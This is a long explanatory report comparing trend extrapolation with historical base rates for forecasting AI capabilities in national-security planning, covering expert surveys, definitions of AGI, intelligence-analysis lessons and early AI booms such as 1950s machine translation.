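# Forecasting AI for security planning: extrapolating capability trends versus base rates from overhyped technologies

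## What the two methods are and what each is asked to predict

Forecasting AI for security planning means estimating how capable AI will become, and by when, so that governments, armed forces and companies can prepare for what attackers and defenders will do with it. Analysts mostly use one of two methods. Some measure how fast AI systems have been improving and extend the trend. Others look at how comparable technologies turned out, including earlier AI booms, and expect the current boom to go roughly the same way. The two methods can produce dates decades apart, and errors in either direction do harm. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national-security practitioners. In its foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think-tank head Philip Reiner warn that people who misjudge AI will rely on it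 too much in some areas and underestimate it in others.

An example question is whether AI will do most remote professional work by 2030. Remote professional work here means whatever a lawyer, programmer or analyst can do from a computer at home.

A trend forecaster starts with measurements such as those in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). Experienced workers judged how well AI models handled more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the pace holds, the best models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a just-acceptable quality, so the trend forecaster answers "probably yes".

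A base-rate forecaster starts with the history of other technologies. American factories began adopting electric motors two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. If AI follows that course, offices will still be reorganising around it in 2030, so the base-rate forecaster answers "probably no".

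### The vocabulary of each method

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In an invented example, a forecaster lists twenty office technologies whose promoters promised to replace most clerical work within five years, and finds that one of them did. The base rate is one in twenty, so the forecaster's starting estimate for AI is 5%. The hard part is choosing the reference class. Comparing AI with factory technologies such as the electric motor suggests that widespread use will take decades, while comparing it with consumer software suggests a shorter wait, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

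Forecasters call this approach the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. The inside view judges a case by its own details, such as how the models work, who funds them and what obstacles they face. Extending a trend in measurements of AI is mostly an inside-view method, though a careful trend forecaster will also ask how often similar curves have continued for another five years, which is a question about base rates.

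Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. For AI, three measurements do most of the work:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some chosen date gives effective compute. If compute grew fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew twelvefold.
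- Time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR, which publishes the best-known series, put one leading model at nearly five hours in December 2025. That model should finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

Forecasters often express growth in any of these as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate.

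The shape of the curve can settle the answer before anyone looks at AI at all. The success rate that Mertens and colleagues measured rose by about ten percentage points in five quarters. A straight line at that pace passes 100% in the middle of 2029, which is impossible. A quantity with a ceiling needs an S-curve, meaning growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The simplest S-curve for a success rate multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor in each period. A 60% rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% is odds of about 2.33 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.56 over the five quarters. Four more steps of the same size lead to the third quarter of 2030:

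$$2.33 \times 1.56^4 \approx 13.7$$

Odds of 13.7 to 1 equal a success rate of 93%, well within the published range. This rough check uses two rounded figures and does not replace a fitted model, but it shows that a trend forecast requires little calculation.

Compute and time horizons have no obvious ceiling, which makes an S-curve harder to recognise, because its early part and a true exponential fit the same data almost equally well. Forecasters have long mistaken one for the other. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount how the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904, generalised it into a law of acceleration, and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also describe the standard reply, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that each technology levels off but its successor starts a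 steeper S-curve, so overall growth stays exponential. Whether that reply holds for AI depends on whether successor technologies keep arriving, which a fit to the current curve cannot show.

### Which event?

The two answers about remote work may not conflict, because "AI will do most remote professional work" could mean that AI is able to do the work or that employers are using it for the work. So the first step of any forecast is to define the event it predicts.

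Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once any AI system has it, most likely inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when organisations have built the capability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Usually, computer scientists forecast capability and economists forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

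The same person can hold both views at once. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 but expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projection.

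Forecasters also have to predict how long the gaps between stages will last. The gaps lasted decades for electric motors, but a software company can reach most of its customers overnight through the cloud, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. They advise against assuming that future gaps will be as long as past ones.

A security analyst may care about capability alone. An education ministry loses little by waiting for labour-market data before it acts, but a dangerous capability can do harm long before many people use it. One intelligence service with early access or one thief with a copy of the model is enough. Procurement, retraining, liability and other things that slow adoption in an ordinary firm probably don't slow an attacker much. Sarma and colleagues therefore want capability developments to inform safety and security measures.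 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have frameworks under which specific dangerous abilities trigger stricter safeguards, whether or not anyone would call the model AGI.

Deployment still matters to the analysis, because whether a new hacking ability favours the attacker depends partly on how many defenders use it too, and most defenders are ordinary organisations that get new tools through procurement. Many security analysts also habitually wait for proof of use because they have seen other promised technologies disappoint.

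### How much the wording changes the date

Forecasts of the same stage can still use different thresholds. In this report, AGI means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Other forecasters require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Still others forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, a threshold based on AI's effects rather than its abilities. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues caution that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions.

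In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people.

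| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

It is tempting to read the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 as the time AI would need to spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues do read it that way at one point, where they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording rules this out. Both definitions concern what machines could do, and AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction, and its human authors list the conflation of distinct concepts among the recurring errors they had to correct.)

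The researchers as a group expect full automation to become feasible two generations after high-level machine intelligence. Slow adoption wouldn't explain this gap, because the forecasts concern feasibility. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it seems they can do every occupation too, and full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The most likely explanation is that people imagine different things when they think about tasks and whole jobs, and that few of them have a settled view of either. The framing of the question also affects the answer. AI Impacts asked some people for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year and others for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and such differences can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

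A planner should therefore put little weight on the specific dates 2047 and 2116. The change between surveys is better evidence because the organisers asked similar people similar questions a year apart. The forecast date moved earlier under both definitions.

Forecasts that use the same term may also be predicting different things. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, seventeen years earlier than the researchers' median for the same term. But its definition covers only cognitive tasks, which excludes plumbing and surgery, and its respondents were different people answering at a later date. The two medians alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the definition, the respondents or the date.

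A comparison within one panel is cleaner. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions). In the April and May 2026 round, the panel's AGI question required AI to outdo experts in the top tenth of their field on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median date was 2050. The panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' answer as 2030 and the superforecasters' as 2028. A briefing could therefore quote the same panel to suggest that advanced AI is about twenty years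 away or only a few.

### Three questions that someone could score

Readers learn nothing from a forecast that no one can score, even after its date has passed. Lee gives a recent example from the annual *State of AI Report*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions for the following year and later grades them in public. Benaich graded two of the ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. The 2026 edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining it, so whoever grades that prediction next autumn will have to choose a meaning after seeing the outcome.

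"AGI by 2030" has the same fault. Here is one way to turn it into questions with a date, a threshold and somebody to settle the matter:

1. Capability: by 31 December 2030, will an independent evaluator report that an AI system, released or unreleased, completed at least 80% of a secret set of tasks from thirty large remote professions? Each task should take an experienced professional eight hours, the system should get no human help, and it should cost no more than the professional's pay.
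2. Deployment: in a national survey of employers at the end of 2030, will most employers in those thirty professions report that AI does more than half of the work, counted by the hours people would need for it?
3. Transformation: according to official figures, will the US economy grow by an average of at least 3.5% a year, after inflation, from 2028 to 2030?

Another forecaster could reasonably choose different numbers for any of these questions. The growth question is the crudest, because a construction boom could push growth past the threshold without AI doing anyone's job, and a recession could hide a real effect of AI. A security analyst would probably replace it with a measure of harm or military advantage. The capability question also has weaknesses, because a controlled test may miss what a system can do in real use, and a company may never show its strongest model to an evaluator.

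Some well-defined events are still hard to score. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team with no AI. This is clearly a capability inside a laboratory, and it is defined far more precisely than "AGI". But no company will ever face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer whether the milestone had been reached.

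What a forecast means also depends on who will judge the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that experts gave one scenario of AI progress a 23% chance. The panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say that the scenario had come closest to events. A panelist who was certain that another scenario would come closest, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose this one, should have answered 25%. The institute corrected the sentence after readers objected.

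Separating the three questions shows how both forecasters from the beginning can be right. Suppose the trend forecaster gives the capability question 85% and the base-rate forecaster gives the transformation question 5%. In 2029 a laboratory's system passes the test. At the end of 2030, a fifth of employers say that AI does most of the work, and growth has averaged 2.5%. Both forecasts score well, but a minister who had heard only "AGI by 2030, yes or no?" would have thought that one of the two advisers must be badly wrong.

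The questions also constrain one another. Employers can hardly hand over most of the work to AI that can't do it, so, roughly,

$$P(\text{deployed}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{deployed, given capable})$$

With a 60% chance of the capability and a 15% chance that employers would then adopt it in time, the chance of deployment by 2030 is 9%. Trends in AI performance mainly help estimate the chance of the capability, while the record of how slowly earlier technologies spread mainly helps estimate the chance of adoption.

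### The disagreement that remains

Even when both forecasters answer the capability question, they will often disagree for reasons other than its wording. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions about timelines.

Survey evidence suggests that a good part of the dispute is about capability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, though this comparison is looser because the jobs differ. In both groups, people who expected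 AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason alike about consequences but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do. The gap doesn't show who is right, because Anthropic's staff see the technology up close but also have a stake in it.

More measurement won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores but still give different dates for advanced AI, because they disagree about what a benchmark score shows. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about how technology changes in general, and only secondarily about AI itself. That seems too strong for the narrower question of capability, where next year's test results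 should change any honest forecaster's estimate. Their argument fits better when the forecast is for a later date and a broader event.

Forecasters still disagree about whether to trust AI's own recent measurements or the record of other technologies that also looked unstoppable for a while. A base-rate forecaster may doubt that the curve will continue until 2030, in which case the relevant evidence is trends in chips, electricity and money. Or the forecaster may accept the projection, including its 93% figure, but doubt that it measures the right thing. Its tasks are text-based and require only minimally sufficient quality, while the capability question concerns a full day's professional work without help. A continued rise in test scores would answer only the first doubt. Recent results have favoured the trend side. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*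 (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasters underestimated progress in the eighteen months to October 2026. But forecasters' predictions don't always divide by method. Superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, gave the earlier date for the eight-hour tasks.

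## Why security analysts often start from historical base rates

Many security analysts treat a forecast of very fast AI progress like a report of a new enemy weapon, and ask how often such reports have turned out to be true. Their training and their memory of earlier false alarms encourage this. They also distrust forecasters who sell the technology, and many believe that military power depends more on adopting a technology than on inventing it. These are all reasons for some caution about AI, but they apply to different events, and only some involve counting past cases.

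The habit of starting from base rates is hard to measure, but Teddy Collins, who helped write the US government's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, gives an example in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He says defence and intelligence officials would agree that AI was going to be a very big deal, then name one process that it might speed up by 30% within eighteen months. Many others in Washington expect more from AI. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission on China called for an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

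### Tradecraft and the tournaments

Intelligence training warns analysts about vivid evidence. A much-used text is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles that Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. In an example from the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a US pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked a reconnaissance flight at twilight. The pilot identified aircraft correctly in 80% of tests, and 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese, while the rest are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would recognise 12 of the 15 Cambodian aircraft and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" reports would be right, so the chance that the fighter was Cambodian is 41%, although most people put it at 80%.

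The usual lesson is to respect the base rate. But the pilot's report also nearly tripled the probability, from 15% to 41%, and a second, independent report from an equally reliable pilot would raise it to 74%. So an analyst who stays at the base rate through repeated measurements has misread the example too. (AI benchmarks may not be independent in this way. If all of them use tasks that are tidier than real work, they will all mislead in the same direction.)

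Heuer's analyst also knows exactly how many fighters of each kind are in the area. Nobody has a comparable count of technologies like AI, and Heuer concedes that most intelligence judgments concern unique situations that have no statistical probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recommend Bayesian methods where there is no reference class, which means stating a degree of belief given the available evidence. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the analyst a historical frequency to start from, which is what made the base rate attractive.

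The same chapter has advice about scenarios. If a story has three steps and each has a 70% chance, the whole story has a 34% chance, and a fourth such step lowers it to 24%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as plausible details are added, because each one makes it easier to picture. This is a good reason to be wary of month-by-month accounts of how AI will transform the world. Heuer also describes the reverse error, in which people dismiss an event when they can't picture a path to it. Many dismissed the breakup of the Soviet Union this way, because nothing in the previous fifty years resembled it.

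For a long time nobody knew how well such advice worked. The intelligence agencies used structured techniques to make analysts' reasoning rigorous and visible, but a RAND review found that they had made little effort to check whether these techniques improved the analysis. Better evidence came from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

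Five university-based teams gave probabilities for political, economic and security events. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, draw on the winning team's records, which cover 498 closed questions, most of them open for weeks or months. They score each forecast on a yes-or-no question with a Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

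The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains how it beat the simple average of the crowd. The project trained forecasters to avoid common biases, rewarded rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, put the best performers together and tuned the formulas that combined their answers. Its forecasts were also more accurate than those of professional analysts with access to classified information, according to earlier work cited in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

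Using base rates makes forecasts more accurate, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over a control group, but base rates were only one of several lessons in the training. Karvetski found in 2022 that forecasters who reasoned from comparison classes tended to be more accurate. This was among the strongest correlations in that study, but those forecasters may also have been better in other ways.

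The project's probability training told forecasters to consider reference classes, but also to extrapolate over time when a quantity varied continuously, as trend forecasters do with training compute. An older study by Tetlock also lends some support to extrapolation. Its 284 experts answered more than 27,000 questions over fifteen years and did little better than dilettantes or simple extrapolation formulas, according to *Driving in the Dark* (2011) by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. That result should lower an analyst's confidence in any expert's story about AI, including a sceptical one.

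The tournament also had a short forecasting horizon. Over a few months, most governments survive and most borders stay where they are, so forecasters who start from the past record will usually do well. The tournament therefore provides much weaker evidence about a five-year forecast of something that keeps doubling.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Analysts also remember threats that proved smaller than predicted. In the mid-1950s, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by 1960, but the Soviet force stayed below 200. In August 1958, amid fears of a missile gap, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Satellite photographs later revealed very few launch sites, and in September 1961 the agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

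The missile estimate wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would quickly deploy the missiles it was able to build. Soviet engineers had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but the first model was cumbersome and Soviet leaders chose to wait for better ones. The missile gap is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of what an adversary will do with AI, but not forecasts that the AI will exist. Soviet missile production then accelerated in the 1960s. American projections were too low for much of the decade, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States. An analyst who overcorrected for the missile gap would have underestimated this buildup.

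In the 1990s many American strategists expected a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, computer networks and guided weapons would let commanders see and control the whole battlefield. The technology did spread, but commanders didn't gain that control. Guided weapons rose from about 8% of the munitions that the US-led coalition dropped in the 1991 Gulf War to about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet Danzig reports that roadside bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths in Iraq from summer 2005 to spring 2008, and the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. Extrapolating the trend in guided weapons would have correctly predicted their spread but not how the war went.

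These cases don't amount to a base rate, because they include only overestimates. A fair count would also include underestimates. On 20 September 1949 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before. A reference class containing only the American program would have worked very well, since the United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test and the Soviet Union took 32. But the CIA didn't know when the first Soviet reactor had started.

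In 1962, CIA analysts used precedent and it misled them. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) recounts that Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's Office of National Estimates, wanted to create a science of prediction. That September, his office judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the move would not fit past Soviet practice, but the missiles were already arriving. A Hoover Institution study (2026) lists behaviour that breaks with historical patterns as one of the traditional kinds of strategic surprise. Analysts who rely on those patterns will usually be right but will miss the most important exceptions.

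### Who gains from a fast forecast

People who sell AI have obvious reasons to predict rapid progress, or at least a desperate race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Donald Trump's second inauguration, telling the president that America must win "the AI War". AI companies have cited the same race when asking for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) describes the present as the greatest technological change in human existence, and the people it lists include staff of Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic.

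Sceptics emphasise that some people who make dramatic forecasts stand to gain from them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, points out that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund with the same thesis. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the security scholar Jon Lindsay compares AGI to cyberwar, where people who stood to gain talked up catastrophic attacks and neglected ordinary espionage.

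Having a stake in a technology is a reason to discount someone's testimony about it, but a much weaker reason to discount a measurement that outsiders can repeat, such as METR's time horizons. People with a stake are also sometimes right. In 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at a chip maker, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling rapidly for a decade, and the doubling went on for much longer.

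Incentives can also favour forecasts of slow change. Danzig quotes the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's observation that Pentagon officials, when they tolerate thinking about the future at all, try to make sure it resembles the one they have planned for. The delay over blast-resistant vehicles in Iraq had a similar cause, since service leaders disliked vehicles that were useful only in the kind of campaign they hoped would soon be over. An air force with a thirty-year aircraft programme likewise has reason to prefer a future in which AI changes little.

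### Adoption before invention

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that states gain from a military innovation when they can afford it and can reorganise their forces around it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but Japan and the United States used it far more effectively in the Second World War. Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), finding that the advantage from technologies with many uses, such as electricity, goes to the country that spreads them widely. That depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

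Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, expect AI to advance step by step, as electricity and the combustion engine did. They want Washington to prioritise practical adoption over a race to AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, also reject the idea of a single sprint. They count at least five races with China, including one to get AI into security organisations and another to get it into the economy.

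Horowitz co-authored a study of the IARPA forecasting tournament, Mellers, Stone and colleagues' *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), but the adoption theory predicts which countries will benefit from AI capabilities once they exist, not what those capabilities will be. Its historical cases also give no clear waiting time. Horowitz and Kahn start the story of electricity with Benjamin Franklin in 1752 and end it when most homes had power outlets. If the story of AI starts with the first research programmes of the 1950s, about seventy years have already passed, and the comparison doesn't show how many remain.

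The theory is weakest for capabilities that can do harm before many people use them. Nuclear weapons were very expensive to invent, but an air force that already had bombers could use them almost at once. Some cyber capabilities may be similar. Danzig told ChinaTalk that whoever first uses AI to find software flaws gains a large but temporary advantage.

### What the essays on AGI actually count

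O'Shaughnessy (2023) made the sceptical case soon after ChatGPT appeared, in a Carnegie Endowment essay titled *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. Kannegieter, Horowitz and Kahn, and Lindsay have since made versions of the same argument. All four essays mention history, but some rely on it much more than others.

| | Past cases mentioned | Frequencies given | Main support for the argument |
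|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy | Short-lived trends in machine learning; earlier digital tools | None | Technical limits and cost |
| Kannegieter | Red scares; the domino theory | None | Technical limits |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Electricity; the combustion engine | Failure rates of AI projects | Slow adoption and technical limits |
| Lindsay | Exaggerated cyber threats | None | Commercial interests; the nature of intelligence |

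O'Shaughnessy comes close to giving a base rate by writing that the history of machine learning is full of short-lived trends, but doesn't count them or the trends that lasted. On the other side, Kannegieter quotes Aschenbrenner's rule that one should "never bet against deep learning", because sceptics keep naming things it can't do and keep being wrong. This also appeals to a track record that nobody has counted. Kannegieter replies with problems that deep learning had not yet solved, but doesn't count those either.

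The first two essays rely mainly on technical limits, which can go out of date quickly. Kannegieter noted that the best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43% in July 2024, when people averaged 84%. By December, OpenAI's o3 model had passed 75%, and with far more computing power it beat the human average. O'Shaughnessy doubted that developers could sustain rising costs when their spending on training was growing by hundreds of millions of dollars. Two years later, Lindsay cited a forecast of $3 trillion in cumulative investment in American data centres by 2029. These changes don't make Aschenbrenner's date right. But both limits were specific enough for anyone to see when they had moved, and a planner who relied on either in 2023 or 2024 had to revise the forecast soon afterwards.

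Kannegieter's argument also has the structure that Heuer warned about, since AGI by 2027 requires developers to overcome several obstacles in time, including limited reasoning, a shortage of training data and models' tendency to make things up. If each of these three had a 70% chance of being overcome (Kannegieter gives no figures), the chance of overcoming all three would be 34%. That calculation treats the obstacles as unrelated, but a model that reasons better will probably make fewer things up and learn more from the same data. If overcoming the first obstacle raised the chance of overcoming each of the others to 90%, the chance of overcoming all three would be 57%.

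Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. No base rate could support that estimate, because even a long run of failed technologies leaves some chance that the next will succeed. The estimate rests on a demanding definition of AGI, as a single system that exceeds human ability in every area, and on a philosophical claim that computers cannot care about anything or make commitments. A planner could accept both and still have to prepare for AI that is very good at breaking into networks, since that doesn't require it to care about anything.

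Only Horowitz and Kahn give frequencies. By some estimates, more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys report that 88% of pilots never reach production. An official planning a new AI project should start from these base rates, but they concern only deployment. Even for deployment, they are easy to misuse, because the failure rate for a single pilot is not the failure rate for an organisation that runs several. If an organisation ran ten independent pilots, each with a 12% chance of reaching production, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did.

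Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay on arms control, uses earlier technologies as a reference class. It groups them by the kind of harm they do and observes that leaders feel less urgency to control information technologies, whose harms are intangible and whose uses are ambiguous. It then asks why AGI would be an exception. This forecast is about how governments will behave, and past cases seem a much better guide to that than to what the next model will be able to do.

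Horowitz has kept the same emphasis in 2026. In January he contributed to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, whose introduction emphasises governance, adoption and strategic competition over speculative breakthroughs. In February he and Kahn published "Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation", so they now worry that adoption can be too fast as well as too slow.

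Skepticism about AI forecasts has eased elsewhere. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US Marine Corps University, says that until recently military experts could laugh at AI futurists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends a small federal office to extrapolate trends, and argues that such an office would have foreseen the current energy bottleneck years earlier.

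### Planning for a failed forecast

Other security analysts distrust both kinds of forecast. The first five of Danzig's ten propositions in *Driving in the Dark* explain why officials will always demand long-term predictions and why those predictions will keep failing. Danzig borrows an example from a US military planning document. In 1900 a British strategist would have worried about France. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany the enemy, and by 1920 Germany had lost a war and Britain was in a naval race with the United States and Japan. The timing of events is even harder to predict. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades, yet bond prices barely moved in the weeks after the assassination at Sarajevo.

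The other five propositions are about buying and building things that will still be useful when the forecast fails:

- Make decisions faster, and put off those that can wait until more is known.
- Build factories that can switch products quickly.
- Prefer equipment that can be adapted to new uses.
- Buy more equipment for the short term.
- Let different designs and suppliers compete.

Danzig's example of a flexible factory is a Pentagon research programme that could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within sixteen weeks, without anyone having to predict the virus.

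The claim that long-term forecasts usually fail is itself a base rate, and Danzig's evidence for it is uneven. He cites Tetlock's study, which counted both hits and misses. But he also lists about half a dozen events that American planners in 1990 failed to foresee, including the breakup of the Soviet Union and the attacks of September 11, without saying how many things the planners got right. In the same paper, he criticises people who admire Churchill's successful predictions and forget the failed ones.

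Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, apply this tradition to AGI. They argue that policymakers could see many of the forces behind September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but failed to plan for the most severe forms these events might take. They conclude that leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, should be ready to adapt to an AI crisis this decade. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that officials should take precautions despite uncertainty about AGI.

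Analysts usually use scenarios to plan under uncertainty. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The rise of the futurists*, distinguish a probabilistic approach to AI, based on how likely each outcome is, from a possibilistic one, based on what could happen. RAND has described eight long-run geopolitical outcomes of AGI, which vary with how widely its development and ownership are spread. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also offers eight possible worlds, and argues that Washington needs a way to choose under uncertainty more than it needs another prediction. However, Danzig cites earlier RAND work that found any small set of scenarios to be an arbitrary choice and used software to generate thousands or even millions of them instead.

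Planners can't set a budget from scenarios alone, because they still have to decide how much to spend on each. A precaution that costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so an analyst who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 85% should both buy it. If the precaution costs $300 million, the threshold rises to 30% and the two analysts will disagree. Officials can start on the cheap precautions without settling the argument about timelines, but for the expensive ones they need to estimate the probability of the loss.

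Danzig's own view of AI has elements of both camps. In the ChinaTalk interview, he is sceptical of AGI as a concept and expects uneven progress, with no single decisive moment. But he also expects AI to bring changes as great as the move from feudalism to capitalism, perhaps in less than a decade instead of two centuries. He advises using today's AI to find and repair flaws in defenders' software before attackers find them, and building expertise inside government now. Both steps would be useful even if progress slowed.

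## How to build a base rate from past AI booms and other technologies

Most sceptical essays about AGI appeal to the history of technology without counting cases. To calculate a frequency, a forecaster first has to list the cases and record the same facts about each: what the promoters promised and by when, what they delivered, who funded them and why the funding stopped. For AI, the usual list has four entries, from machine translation in the 1950s to expert systems in the 1980s.

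### Four AI booms

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded research on systems that could do the same for ordinary Russian documents. They then sought advice from an outside committee, ALPAC, which judged the work by its practical benefits, not its scientific interest, in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966).

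The research failed that test. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reviews the committee's evidence. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. Readers needed about twice as long to get through uncorrected machine output, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Translators were also plentiful, and one government service had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 in a typical month. Funding stopped partly because machines translated badly and partly because people did the job well enough for little pay.

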